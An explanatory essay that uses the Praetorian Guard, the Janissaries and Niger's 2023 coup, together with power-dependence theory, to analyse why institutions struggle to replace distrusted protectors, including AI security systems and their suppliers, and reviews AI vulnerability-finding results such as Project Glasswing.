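# Irreplaceable guards and institutional dependence on AI for security

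## What does it mean to depend on a guard who cannot be replaced?

An irreplaceable guard is a protector whom a ruler cannot dismiss without putting himself in more danger than the guard poses. The guard may be one man, a corps of soldiers or, in the modern version of the problem, a company or an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Governments and firms now use AI to defend computer networks, run surveillance and help secure physical sites. In either version, someone no longer trusts his protector but has no other. Historians and philosophers have written about the human case for centuries, and in the 1960s and 1970s sociologists worked out what makes the holder of a position hard to dismiss.

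### Rome in 193

The Praetorian Guard protected the Roman emperor, but in March 193 its soldiers killed the emperor Pertinax and sold his place to another man. In his *Roman History* (English translation, Loeb Classical Library, 1927), Cassius Dio, who was a senator at the time, traces the trouble to the first night of Pertinax's reign. Conspirators had murdered the emperor Commodus and offered the throne to Pertinax, an old general. He went secretly to the guards' camp and won them over by promising each man 12,000 sesterces. But he ended his speech by saying that much was amiss and that he would put it right with their help. The guards took this to mean that they would lose the privileges Commodus had given them. They were angry but kept quiet about it.

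Pertinax found only one million sesterces in the treasury, so he sold Commodus's statues, horses and weapons to pay the guards what he had promised. He also stopped them from plundering. Herodian, a Greek historian of the period (translated by Edward Echols, 1961), wrote that only the praetorians complained under Pertinax, because they missed the violence and looting. The guards first plotted to make a consul named Falco emperor, but failed. Their prefect, Laetus, had helped put Pertinax on the throne and had not got what he wanted in return. After the plot failed, he executed many of the soldiers and pretended that the emperor had ordered it. The others feared that they would be next. About 200 of them went to the palace with drawn swords, and the porters and freedmen opened the doors.

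Dio thought that Pertinax could probably have killed these men, since he had the night-guard and some cavalry at hand, or could at least have shut the gates and escaped. Instead, Pertinax went out to reason with them. All but one looked at the ground and put their swords away, but that one attacked him and the rest joined in, ending his reign after 87 days. Even if the night-guard and cavalry could have saved him that day, it is much less clear whether they could have protected him from the rest of the corps for the next month.

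Pertinax's father-in-law Sulpicianus, the prefect of the city, was already in the camp, where Pertinax had sent him to restore order, and he began to bargain for the throne. Didius Julianus, a rich senator, came to the gates and bid against him from outside while soldiers carried the offers back and forth. Sulpicianus reached 20,000 sesterces a man. Julianus shouted 25,000, showed the sum on his fingers, and suggested to the guards that Sulpicianus might avenge Pertinax. They let Julianus in and declared him emperor. In Herodian's version, a day or two passed before the guards with the loudest voices announced from the camp wall that the empire was for sale. The guards turned Sulpicianus away because he was related to Pertinax, and they promised to escort the buyer safely to the palace under arms.

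The two accounts differ in some details, but in both, the sellers would also have to protect the buyer, and they chose one who seemed unlikely to punish them. That evening Julianus told the Senate that he had come alone. Dio, who was in the room, noted that heavily armed troops had surrounded the building and that many more stood inside.

### The predicament as an argument

Julianus could now keep his office only with the help of the men who had just murdered his predecessor. We can write his position as four premises and a conclusion, alongside the corresponding argument about institutions and AI.

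| | The ruler | The institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enemies would kill or depose him if nobody protected him. | Attackers would do it serious harm if its defences failed. |
| 2 | Only his present guards can protect him. | Only the AI it now uses can keep those attackers out. |
| 3 | If he dismisses the guards, he has no protection until he finds others. | If it removes the AI, its defences are weaker until a substitute works. |
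| 4 | He expects more harm from that interval and its consequences than from keeping guards he distrusts. | It expects more harm from that interval and its consequences than from keeping AI it distrusts. |
| 5 | So he cannot safely dismiss them. | So it cannot safely remove the AI. |

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows in both columns. Few would dispute that emperors have enemies or that networks have attackers. The claim that only the present guard can provide protection is much harder to establish. In Rome it was true only for a matter of weeks. Three generals had three legions each, and any of these armies could have protected an emperor, but they were in Britain, Syria and Pannonia (on the Danube), too far away to arrive sooner. "Only" therefore has to mean "only in the time available". In the AI column the premise is also ambiguous, because "the AI it now uses" could mean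 one program, everything that one company sells, or AI as such.

The comparison of harms is a matter of degree. A ruler who is certain that his guards will kill him tonight should take his chances without them, however bad those chances are. The argument also doesn't require the guard to be disloyal, since a ruler may distrust loyal men. It applies even to an AI system with no aims of its own, because an institution may distrust a perfectly obedient system because of the company that controls it.

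### Dependence and power

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gave a definition of dependence that fits both columns. One party depends on another more heavily the more he wants something that the other helps him to get, and less heavily the more easily he can get it elsewhere. The cost of getting it elsewhere counts, so an alternative that exists but is ruinously expensive does little to reduce dependence. Emerson left the exact form of the function to empirical research and committed himself only to the two directions. He then defined one party's power over another as the amount of resistance that the first could overcome in the second, and set the two quantities equal:

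P(guard over ruler) = D(ruler on guard)

The guard's power over the ruler consists of the ruler's dependence on the guard. Power is therefore part of a relationship, and "the guards were powerful" is incomplete without saying over whom. The guard can also have this power without using it. It shows only when the guard demands something the ruler would rather refuse, so a long quiet period is weak evidence that the ruler is free.

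Emerson allowed that someone we depend on for one thing can make demands about another. His example is a person who depends on someone for love and respect and follows them into crime. The praetorians supplied safety, and in return they took money, licence to plunder and eventually the choice of emperor.

The guards also depended on having an emperor, because an emperor paid them, but it did not have to be any particular one. On the evening of the auction they had two candidates, each of whom could get the throne only through them. Emerson made the same point with an example about children. A child who finds a second playmate gradually comes to dominate the first, who has nobody else to play with.

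He listed four changes that would bring an unequal relation back towards balance. Applied to a ruler, they come out roughly as follows:

1. The ruler comes to want the protection less, for example because he gives up the throne.
2. He finds other protectors.
3. He makes the guards want more of what he gives them, which Emerson called giving status.
4. He closes off the guards' other options. Emerson connected this with coalitions, and two bidders who had agreed not to compete would have left the praetorians with one buyer.

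Roman emperors relied heavily on status to keep their guards loyal. In the fifth chapter of *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (Standard Ebooks edition), Edward Gibbon writes that even the best established emperors flattered the guards, overlooked their offences and paid them a large gift at each accession, which the guards could claim by law from the time of Claudius. This tied the guards to the office but hardly at all to the man who held it, and the accession gift, if anything, gave them a reason to want new emperors.

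Emerson distinguished these four changes from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that meeting the demands hurts less. An institution does this when it drops its objections to a supplier's terms. It may well be more comfortable afterwards, but it is still just as dependent on the supplier.

### What makes a position hard to do without

Baseball teams prize a good pitcher above a good centre fielder, and Emerson asked whether this is because pitching matters more or because good pitchers are harder to find. He leaned towards scarcity. Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, took up much the same question for the departments of an organisation and proposed that a department's power comes from a combination of conditions:

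- **Coping with uncertainty.** The department deals with events that nobody can foresee, so that everyone else can carry on working.
- **Centrality.** Many other activities are connected with the department's work, and they stop soon after it stops.
- **Non-substitutability.** Nobody else, inside or outside, can readily do the same job.

In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, a short look back from 1989, Hickson recalled starting from a textbook footnote, which said that the French sociologist Michel Crozier was about to publish a book on how power goes to those who control areas of uncertainty. The best-known case in that book, *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), is a set of state-owned tobacco factories in France. Rules settled nearly everything in the factories except what happened when a machine broke down. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, and the production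 workers had to wait for them, so the maintenance workers had influence far beyond their formal rank. They protected this position by making themselves harder to replace than the machines required. Drawings and repair instructions disappeared from the workshops, and newcomers learned the trade from the older men.

Hickson and his team tested the theory first in small breweries and then in packaging factories. They picked these sites because the departments were the same from one to the next, and Hickson reported clear results. Coping with uncertainty mattered most, followed by how quickly other work stopped without the department, non-substitutability, and the number of other departments affected. No department became very powerful by coping with uncertainty alone; it also needed at least a moderate score on another of these factors.

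Later results were more mixed. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, drew on questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version of the theory. Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, disputed the theory's reasoning. They found that a department's power comes from its place in the overall flow of work, not from the balance of dependence between pairs of departments. A related theory, resource dependence theory, covers relations between separate organisations, such as a customer and its supplier. Nienhüser (2008) reviewed the work on it and judged it "empirically well confirmed".

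That is reasonable support for the general idea, though the studies looked at breweries, factories and universities, and none involved guards. The most useful result to apply here is that non-substitutability came third among the conditions in the first tests. A clerk who alone understands an old filing system is hard to replace but has very little power, because not much stops when he is ill. Security software that nobody can remove may likewise be more of a nuisance than a threat, unless a good deal of other work stops when it does.

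The praetorians met every condition. They dealt with plots and riots, which are hard to predict. After the emperor Tiberius gathered them into one fortified camp at Rome, they had, as Gibbon put it, the sovereign's person, the Senate's authority, the treasury and the capital all in their hands. They lived so close to the palace that they learned how weak the civil government was. They were also hard to replace, because the nearest substitute was an army on the frontier.

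### One guard, the whole corps, or guards at all

Replacing a guard can mean several things. A ruler may replace individual guards. Laetus executed dozens of soldiers, perhaps more, and the Guard continued to exist, but the survivors' reaction suggests that even this is dangerous when the remaining guards think they are next. A ruler may also replace the entire corps if he has a second body of trained men ready to take over, as Septimius Severus had when he installed a new guard later in 193. Or he may try to live without guards.

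The classic statements about despots and their guards concern the last of these. Gibbon wrote that "such formidable servants are always necessary, but often fatal, to the throne of despotism." He reasoned partly from numbers. One man cannot hold down a hundred, however strong or skilled he is, and a hundred armed followers are a poor defence against ten thousand citizens, but ten or fifteen thousand guards can terrify the largest capital.

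A generation earlier, Hume had observed in "Of the First Principles of Government", in *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, that governments must rest on opinion, because the governed outnumber their rulers and so always have force on their side. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he must have led his "mamalukes, or prætorian bands, like men, by their opinion". (The mamalukes, or Mamluks, were the slave soldiers of Egypt.) A despot therefore needs the consent of his armed men, even if he can rule without the consent of nearly everyone else.

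Neither writer claimed that a despot needs the particular guards he has. Gibbon's arithmetic would hold even if an emperor replaced his whole corps every spring. So the two passages support the claim that rulers cannot do without guards, but premise 2, in the form that trapped Julianus, needs a separate argument.

Dependence on AI has four layers, each of which is something an institution might be unable to do without. There are four because two companies often stand between the institution and the system that does the work.

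A model is a trained AI system, such as one version of Claude or GPT. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its makers adjusted in training until the system could do useful work, such as reading network records for signs of an intrusion. Replacing a model with its next version is like replacing one guard.

**One supplier.** The supplier is the company that trains the model and controls access to it or its updates. Usually the customer never holds the model but sends requests to the supplier, which can change the terms or end the service. Leaving a supplier is the counterpart of dismissing the corps, because the customer loses all of that supplier's models at once. In 2026 the US Defense Department set out to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

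An institution may depend on a single integrator, the company that builds a model into a larger system with data feeds, screens and user permissions. The software company Palantir does this with Maven, a system for the US military. The nearest Roman figure is Laetus, prefect of the Praetorian Guard. The emperor's orders reached the guards through him, and when he invented some, they could not tell. An institution may be able to change the model and keep the integrator, but if it leaves the integrator, its staff may lose their way of using any model.

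An institution that gave up AI altogether would go back to human analysts and older software, and would be in the position of a ruler without guards.

An institution may be able to replace what it depends on at one layer but not at another. One that could switch between five suppliers next week might still be unable to work without AI, which would make it like Gibbon's despot and much better off than Julianus. Another might in principle work well without AI, yet need two years to leave its integrator. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer has published, mainly affect the supplier layer. Anyone with suitable computers can keep a copy and run it without permission, so the developer cannot withdraw a model already in use. The user still needs the computers and people who can run them, and must wait for somebody to train the next version.

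### What a dismissal costs

Premise 4 compares two quantities, and it helps to break up the one that is easier to itemise. The replacement loss, R, is the total cost of dismissing a guard:

R = gT + S + Q

Here g is the extra harm that the ruler or institution suffers in each month without proper protection, and T is the number of months until a substitute works. S is the switching cost, meaning the money and labour spent on the change. Q is the lasting loss if the new guard is permanently worse than the old one. All the items have to be in the same unit, such as millions of dollars of expected damage. The formula is a way to keep the items separate, not a published result.

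Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gap causes a loss of 2 a month and lasts 7 months, that switching causes a loss of 5, and that the substitute is worse by 1 in total. The total loss is R = 2 × 7 + 5 + 1 = 20. If the institution had a substitute ready, so that the gap lasted 1 month and switching caused a loss of 1, the total would be R = 2 × 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. R falls by 16, and 12 of that comes from the shorter gap.

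If the institution expects harm of 10 from keeping a guard it distrusts, it is stuck in the first case but can act in the second, even though the guard and the degree of distrust are the same. The predicament therefore depends a good deal on whether someone prepared beforehand. It can also depend on the guard's preparations. When Crozier's maintenance workers let the repair manuals vanish, they in effect raised T for any manager who might have wanted to get rid of them.

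Real cases are messier than this sum. The monthly harm will vary, since attackers who hear about a gap may rush to use it. On a protected government network, T includes the wait for accreditation, the official approval a system needs before it may run there. Q is negative if the substitute is better. Each layer also has its own R. It may be close to zero for a new version from the same supplier, while the R for giving up AI altogether might exceed that of all the other changes combined.

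The formula also assumes that the old guard will not resist being replaced. Pertinax had not even dismissed the Praetorians when they killed him over a false report that he had begun to execute them. If a guard can strike back, the ruler has to add that harm to R, and for a Roman emperor it may well have been the largest part of R.

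## What happened when rulers tried to replace their guards?

The Praetorians who sold the empire kept their posts for only about ten weeks. Septimius Severus, a governor on the Danube, dismissed them. He commanded one of the armies that had been too far away to help Pertinax. Other rulers before and after him tried to get rid of guards they distrusted, with very mixed results. Their attempts are the best test of the premise that only the present guards can protect a ruler.

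### Severus disarms the Guard

In April 193 Severus won over the troops of Illyricum, the provinces along the Danube, and marched on Rome. Didius Julianus was dead before Severus arrived. According to Herodian, Severus wrote privately to the Praetorians' officers, promising rich rewards if they persuaded the men to submit. He also sent an open letter to the camp, ordering the soldiers to leave their weapons behind and come out to greet him, as they did at festivals. The letter let them expect to stay on as his bodyguard. They came in holiday uniform, carrying laurel branches. While they were cheering him, his own soldiers surrounded them.

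Severus told the Praetorians that he would spare their lives. His men stripped them of their uniforms and ceremonial swords, and he forbade them to come within a hundred miles of Rome on pain of death. He had also sent picked men ahead by other roads to occupy the Praetorian camp, in case the dismissed guards ran back for their weapons.

Cassius Dio gives a harsher version, in which Severus executed the men who had taken part in killing Pertinax and banished the rest. Speidel, a historian of the emperors' horse guard, considers Dio by far the most trustworthy writer on these years and Herodian a teller of melodramatic stories. The executions therefore probably happened, and Herodian probably composed the long speech he gives Severus. Dio and Herodian agree that the guards did not know what was coming until a larger army had surrounded them.

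Severus chose his new guards from the best soldiers of that army, so he was never without protection, and T in the replacement loss was close to zero. Earlier emperors had recruited the Guard only from Italy, Spain, Macedonia and Noricum (roughly modern Austria), but Severus opened it to men from all the legions. He wanted guards who knew more about soldiering, and he wanted a prize to offer to brave men. Dio complained that young Italians who would once have enlisted turned to banditry and gladiatorial fighting, and that savage-looking soldiers with terrifying voices filled the city. Dio was a senator and somewhat snobbish about soldiers, but young Italians did lose a career.

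### Two careless dismissals

Roman emperors had made much less careful attempts in 68 and 69, when four men in turn held the throne after Nero. The first, Galba, inherited a cohort of German bodyguards as well as the Praetorians. Suetonius, in *The Life of Galba* (translated by J. C. Rolfe), says that earlier emperors had found these Germans absolutely faithful in many emergencies. Galba sent them home without a reward, claiming that they favoured Gnaeus Dolabella, whose gardens lay near their camp, and Suetonius mentions no resistance.

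Galba dismissed the Germans easily, but this made him more dependent on the Praetorians, whom he was also antagonizing. Their officers had promised them an unusually large gift in his name. He refused to pay it and said he was in the habit of levying soldiers, not buying them. He also discharged Praetorians from time to time on suspicion of having supported Nymphidius, a former prefect who had tried to take power. According to Suetonius, this left the others frightened and indignant.

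In January 69 the Guard declared for a rival, Otho, and Galba sent for help to the other troops in the city. Tacitus describes their responses in *The Histories* (translated by A. S. Kline, 2016). A picked detachment from Illyricum drove his messenger out at spear point. The marines hated him because he had massacred their comrades on his way into Rome. Some German soldiers liked him because he had looked after them when they came back ill from Alexandria, but they hesitated for a long time. In Suetonius's version these Germans rushed to help, but they took a roundabout way because they did not know the city, and arrived after he was dead. They were not the bodyguard he had dismissed, who would have known the streets, though nobody can say whether one faithful cohort would have saved him.

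Vitellius, who defeated Otho in April, had no such shortage of men. Some 60,000 soldiers followed him towards Rome, and he had good reason to get rid of Praetorians who had fought for his enemy. Suetonius, in *The Life of Vitellius*, says that he disbanded all their cohorts by a single edict and ordered the punishment of 120 men who had asked Otho for rewards for their part in Galba's murder. Tacitus describes a slower process. Vitellius first separated the cohorts, then offered honourable discharge, and the men began to hand in their weapons. Tacitus is probably more reliable here, since Murison (1976), in a thesis on Suetonius, found that Suetonius compresses heavily in places and makes mistakes where he seems to be quoting from memory, for instance about Vitellius's forces.

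Vitellius then enrolled sixteen new Praetorian cohorts and four city cohorts, each of a thousand men. He let soldiers choose their own branch of service, so anyone who wanted to live in the capital could join, even if he was unsuitable. Tacitus thought the result "more a random mix than a picked body of men".

Still, the new guards did not murder Vitellius. The men he had dismissed did him more harm. They were trained and angry, and he had done nothing to keep them out of the next war. When Vespasian, the commander in Judaea, claimed the throne in July, he had letters sent to all the armies telling them to offer these men their old places back. They became what Tacitus called "the backbone of the Flavian cause", after Vespasian's family name, Flavius. That December, former Praetorians helped storm their old camp while Vitellius's guards were defending it. Severus took more care with the guards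 he dismissed in 193. He barred them from coming within a hundred miles of Rome, and his men were already inside their camp.

### What the new Guard did

Severus reigned for almost eighteen years and died of an illness. The Guard he had created did not kill him, but it had a part in the deaths of four later emperors:

- In 217 Macrinus, one of the Praetorian prefects, arranged the murder of Severus's son Caracalla during a campaign in Mesopotamia, and then took the throne himself.
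- In 222 the Praetorians killed Elagabalus in their own camp and made his cousin emperor.
- In 238 they dragged Pupienus and Balbinus, who were ruling jointly, out of the palace and killed them both after a reign of about three months.

Herodian, who lived through the events of 238, gives fear of being replaced as a motive for the Praetorians' attack on the emperors Pupienus and Balbinus. Pupienus had brought German troops loyal to him to Rome, and the Praetorians remembered how Severus had tricked their predecessors out of their weapons. When they attacked, Pupienus wanted to call in the Germans, but Balbinus refused because he suspected that his colleague would use them to rule alone. The Praetorians heard that the Germans were on their way and killed both emperors before the Germans could arrive.

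So Severus's trick was much harder to use a second time. A corps that knows how its predecessors lost their jobs may treat the arrival of any other loyal troops as the first step toward its own replacement. The ruler can't easily hide those troops, because they have to be nearby to be useful.

Very few of the men Severus picked in 193 can still have been serving in 238. The later guards came from different provinces and were trained differently, yet they killed emperors much as the old ones had. Severus had replaced the men but still kept a large armed corps camped beside the capital under one or two prefects. He stopped depending on the old Praetorians that day outside Rome, but he and his successors then depended on the new ones.

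### The end of the Praetorians

A later emperor, Galerius, reduced the Guard at about the time he sent tax-gatherers to Rome in 306, according to Lactantius's *On the manner in which the persecutors died*. The few soldiers who remained in the city killed some magistrates and, with the support of a crowd, proclaimed Maxentius emperor. The *Origo Constantini*, a short anonymous history of Constantine's rise and reign, also says that the Praetorians made Maxentius emperor.

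Galerius did have a force to send against them. His colleague, another man named Severus, marched on Rome with an army that had once belonged to Maxentius's father, Maximian. Its soldiers had often enjoyed themselves in the city and wanted to live there. They deserted to Maxentius outside the city walls, and Severus was soon dead. Lactantius, who gives this account, detested Galerius for persecuting Christians and enjoyed recording his failures, but the *Origo* also reports that Severus's followers suddenly deserted him. Galerius's army was much larger than the remnant of the Guard, but it did not help him because its soldiers preferred Maxentius.

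Constantine got rid of the Praetorian Guard in 312. He had just beaten Maxentius outside Rome, where the Praetorians fought on the losing side, so he had an army with him and the guard was already broken. Zosimus writes in *New History* that Constantine punished very few people but abolished the Praetorian troops and destroyed the fortresses where they had lived. By then emperors spent little time in Rome, so a corps based there was less useful to them.

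Constantine still needed guards. Historians usually credit him with founding the Scholae Palatinae, cavalry regiments of perhaps 500 men each, although no direct evidence dates their creation to 312. The emperor controlled the regiments directly, with no overall military commander. This removed the post of prefect of the Guard, which Laetus had used to give orders in Pertinax's name and Macrinus had used to reach the throne.

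Over the next century and a half the Scholae declined into parade troops, and well-connected young men bought places in them. In about 460 the emperor Leo I raised a new corps of 300 men, the Excubitors, to do the actual guarding. In 518 their commander, Justin, became emperor with their support.

### Three sultans and the Janissaries

The Janissaries were the standing infantry of the Ottoman sultans. They served on campaign and garrisoned Istanbul, and they could depose a sultan who offended them. Three sultans set out to replace them or to build an army that might, and the attempts differed mainly in what each sultan had ready before the Janissaries found out.

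| Sultan | Substitute force | What the Janissaries knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osman II, 1622 | None yet; he apparently meant to recruit one in Asia | They heard rumours before he left the capital | They deposed him, and he was dead within days |
| Selim III, 1807 | A new army of more than 20,000 men | They had watched it grow for over a decade | He did not use it, and lost his throne |
| Mahmud II, 1826 | Loyal artillery and other troops in the capital | They thought he was reforming their corps | He destroyed the corps in about a day |

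Osman II blamed the Janissaries for a disappointing campaign against Poland in 1621. The next spring he announced a pilgrimage to Mecca. Word spread that he really meant to raise an army in Anatolia, Syria and Egypt and return with it. In May 1622, as his party prepared to cross to the Asian side of the Bosphorus, the soldiers rebelled and demanded that he cancel the journey and hand over several of his advisers. He agreed to cancel the journey but at first refused to hand over the advisers. The rebels put his uncle Mustafa back on the throne, and Osman was strangled in prison.

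Osman never published a plan to replace the Janissaries, so the evidence for one comes from rumours and from people writing after his death. The English ambassador, Thomas Roe, also reported the plan, which suggests at least that people in the capital widely believed it. Whether they were right hardly matters for the outcome. Osman ran the risk of dismissing his guards while they were all still armed and around him, and the army meant to replace them did not exist.

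From the 1790s Selim III built up a force called the New Order, with European drill and its own treasury, and by the end of 1806 it had over 20,000 men. When local notables and Janissaries in the Balkans resisted its expansion that year, he called the troops back rather than fight. In May 1807 auxiliary soldiers in the forts on the Bosphorus mutinied over orders to wear the new uniforms, and the Janissaries joined them. The New Order troops stayed in their barracks. Selim disbanded them to satisfy the rebels, who deposed him anyway.

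Mahmud II came to the throne in 1808, in the struggle that followed. That November the Janissaries rose against his grand vizier, who had started another new corps, and the vizier died in the fighting. Mahmud gave up the corps. He also had his half-brother killed, which made him the last living male of the dynasty. Emerson's account of power helps to explain why this protected him. The Praetorians could always find another emperor, and the Janissaries had usually had another prince they could enthrone, but after the half-brother's death they had no one to replace Mahmud.

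Mahmud then spent almost eighteen years promoting Janissary officers who would side with him, building up the artillery and winning over the leading religious scholars. When he announced a new drilled force in the spring of 1826, he presented it as a reform of the Janissaries, staffed from their own battalions, and many of their officers signed the agreement. The rank and file revolted in June, a few days after drilling began. Mahmud brought out the banner of the Prophet, called on the people of the city to support him, and sent guns against the barracks. Thousands of Janissaries died, though estimates vary widely. He abolished the corps within days. Historians disagree about whether he meant to provoke the revolt, but he was prepared for it.

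A ruler who replaces his guards needs someone to overpower them and someone to do their work afterwards. Mahmud's artillery overpowered the Janissaries, but he began recruiting the infantry that would replace them only after the massacre, so the empire had a weak army for several years. Russia attacked in 1828 and by the next summer had reached Edirne, some 220 kilometres from the capital. The Ottomans had lost to Russia before with the Janissaries in the field, so their removal doesn't fully explain the defeat. But in 1833, when an Egyptian army was advancing through Anatolia, Mahmud accepted Russian troops on the Bosphorus and relied on them for a few months to protect Istanbul.

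A ruler can tolerate a gap in the second job if his enemies are slow or far away, but he can't tolerate one in the first. So a substitute must be ready before the guards learn that he plans to dismiss them. The substitute must also be willing to fight for him, which Galerius's army was not, and he must be willing to use it, which Selim was not.

### Niger, 2023

On 26 July 2023, soldiers of Niger's presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum at his residence. Their commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, named himself head of state two days later. Tchiani had led the guard since 2011, under the previous president, and Bazoum had kept him on. In March 2021, two days before Bazoum took office, the same guard had stopped an attempted coup at the presidential palace.

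Within days, news organisations reported that Bazoum had been about to dismiss Tchiani. If so, the case looks much like Osman's, in which a plan leaked before the ruler could carry it out. The reports deserve some weight because several outlets carried them and they fit the timing. But they relied largely on unnamed officials and on people close to Bazoum, who had an interest in presenting the coup as one general's attempt to save his job, and several outlets may have spoken to the same few people. Tchiani gave worsening security and bad government as his reasons, which also served his interests. A planned dismissal is plausible but not established, and it may have been only one of several motives.

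The evidence about the reserve is much firmer. On the first day, Bazoum's office said the army was ready to attack the guards if they did not back down. The next day, the army command sided with the guards, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed. France and the United States each had a thousand or more troops in the country, and neither used them to free him. These forces were stronger than his guard, but none would risk a battle once the guards were holding him.

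### The dismissals nobody wrote down

These cases make dismissing a guard look more dangerous than it was, because chroniclers wrote at length about murdered emperors and had little reason to mention a commander who retired to his estates when the emperor asked him to.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose rulers dismissed their guards 100 times and the guards revolted 10 times. If historians recorded 9 of the 10 revolts but only 9 of the 90 quiet dismissals, a reader would find 18 cases, half of them violent, and might conclude that dismissed guards revolt half the time, when the true rate is one in ten.

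Records of some quiet dismissals do survive, usually in a sentence or two, such as that of Galba's Germans, who simply went home. After Vespasian's victory, his general Mucianus had far too many men claiming places in the Guard. They included soldiers of Vitellius who had surrendered, and he took these men in because he could not expel them without much bloodshed. According to Tacitus, the government later discharged with honour those who had reached the right age and length of service, and removed others for misconduct one at a time. He calls this the safest way to break up a large body of men who think alike. Galba had also discharged Praetorians piecemeal, but on suspicion of disloyalty and while he owed them money, so every man who stayed could wonder whether he would be next.

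The record is also distorted in ways that hide danger. A ruler who wanted to dismiss his guards but never dared to may leave no evidence of it, so he appears to have trusted them. Such rulers may make up a large share of all those who ever distrusted their guards. After a coup, people look for a cause, and it is easy to claim that the ruler was about to dismiss his guards, whether or not he was. This is one reason for caution about Osman and Bazoum.

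For these reasons, nobody can work out from such cases how often dismissal succeeds. But Severus, Constantine and Mahmud did replace their guards, which refutes the claim that it can never be done, however many cases are missing. The evidence that a substitute force matters is a little weaker, because it comes from the order of events in each story. Osman's soldiers acted before he had any other army, and Severus's army surrounded the Praetorians when he dismissed them.

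### A new corps or no corps

A ruler's guards are irreplaceable until he can bring in other troops that will obey him. Only the Praetorians could protect Julianus in the spring of 193, but by June Severus could replace them because he had arrived with an army. The Praetorians themselves had changed little in those ten weeks. Constantine and Mahmud also had other troops with them when they acted, though Mahmud had needed years to get his in place.

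None of these rulers went without guards. Severus entered Rome with his whole army in full armour, and Dio records that people blamed him most for relying on its strength rather than on the good will of his colleagues in government. Constantine pulled down the Praetorians' fortresses but still had soldiers to protect him. Mahmud began recruiting new infantry at once. Although their successes support replacing a corps, they offer no evidence for going without one.

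Emerson's list includes giving up the throne as a way to need less protection. Maximian abdicated in 305 and was living in Campania when the Praetorians made his son Maxentius emperor the next year. Maxentius needed an ally and sent his father the purple robe, which Lactantius says Maximian eagerly put on again. Maximian then needed soldiers as much as any other emperor, and he died within a few years.

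## Could institutions still protect themselves without AI?

Unlike those rulers, who never tried to live without guards, institutions protected their networks, streets and fences without AI until a few years ago, using people and much simpler software. Whether they could do so again depends on how much their attackers have changed and whether anyone still remembers how to do the work.

Some of the AI that institutions depend on is old. Machine learning has filtered spam for more than twenty years, and no large organisation could go back to sorting its mail by hand. This dependence bothers hardly anyone, since few people distrust spam filters. The harder cases involve newer systems, especially large language models that read program code and investigate break-ins.

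### Flaws that people had missed

Some software mistakes, called vulnerabilities, let attackers in. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a summary of the telecoms company Verizon's annual report on data breaches, vulnerabilities have overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way into a network for the first time in the report's 19 years.

Programmers have long looked for vulnerabilities by reading code, paying outsiders to attack their systems, and fuzzing, which means feeding a program odd inputs until it crashes. They can still do all of this, but these methods missed many flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations search their software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model kept from the public. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Project Glasswing to Use AI to Fix Software Bugs With AI* described some early finds. One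 was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system chosen for its security. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times.

Work on the web browser Firefox shows how quickly AI can find vulnerabilities. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, according to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The same report said that about 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or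 critical-severity vulnerabilities after one month. Outsiders can't check most of that total, because the partners keep the details private until they have fixed the flaws.

More is public about open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dashboard of what its models have found there. On 2 November 2026 it showed these counts:

| Stage | Findings |
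|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The models also tended to overrate severity. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They agreed with the rating for 1,094 and found that the rest were less serious or not real.

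Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, thinks Project Glasswing has achieved little. In the company's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he credited Anthropic with 442 of the 93,450 vulnerabilities that entered the public catalogue that year, about 0.5%, and found that attackers had used only two of the 442. He also looked at 34 reports on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and accepted six as minor, and nine were still waiting. Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings marked only 217 as fixed, while the dashboard listed 629. Some of the difference may be fixes whose details are still confidential, but the two counts had also disagreed in September. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also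 complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not examine.

The curl result and the muddled counts are good reasons to discount the larger totals. The low number of exploited flaws is a much weaker reason to do so, because the search is meant to fix flaws before attackers use them. Even after a heavy discount, thousands of confirmed vulnerabilities remain, some in code that experts had searched for decades.

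### The people who have to fix them

Finding a vulnerability protects nobody until someone writes a patch and users install it. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, noted that security reports to curl had doubled in a year. According to *Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, the backlog forced two programmes that paid for bug reports, including curl's, to close. In October, Anthropic began offering projects findings that no human had reviewed, which leaves maintainers to check them.

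Users are also slow to fix flaws in their software. Verizon found that about 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of a list of flaws that attackers were already known to be using, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The incidents in the report date from November 2024 to October 2025, before the surge in flaws discovered by AI.

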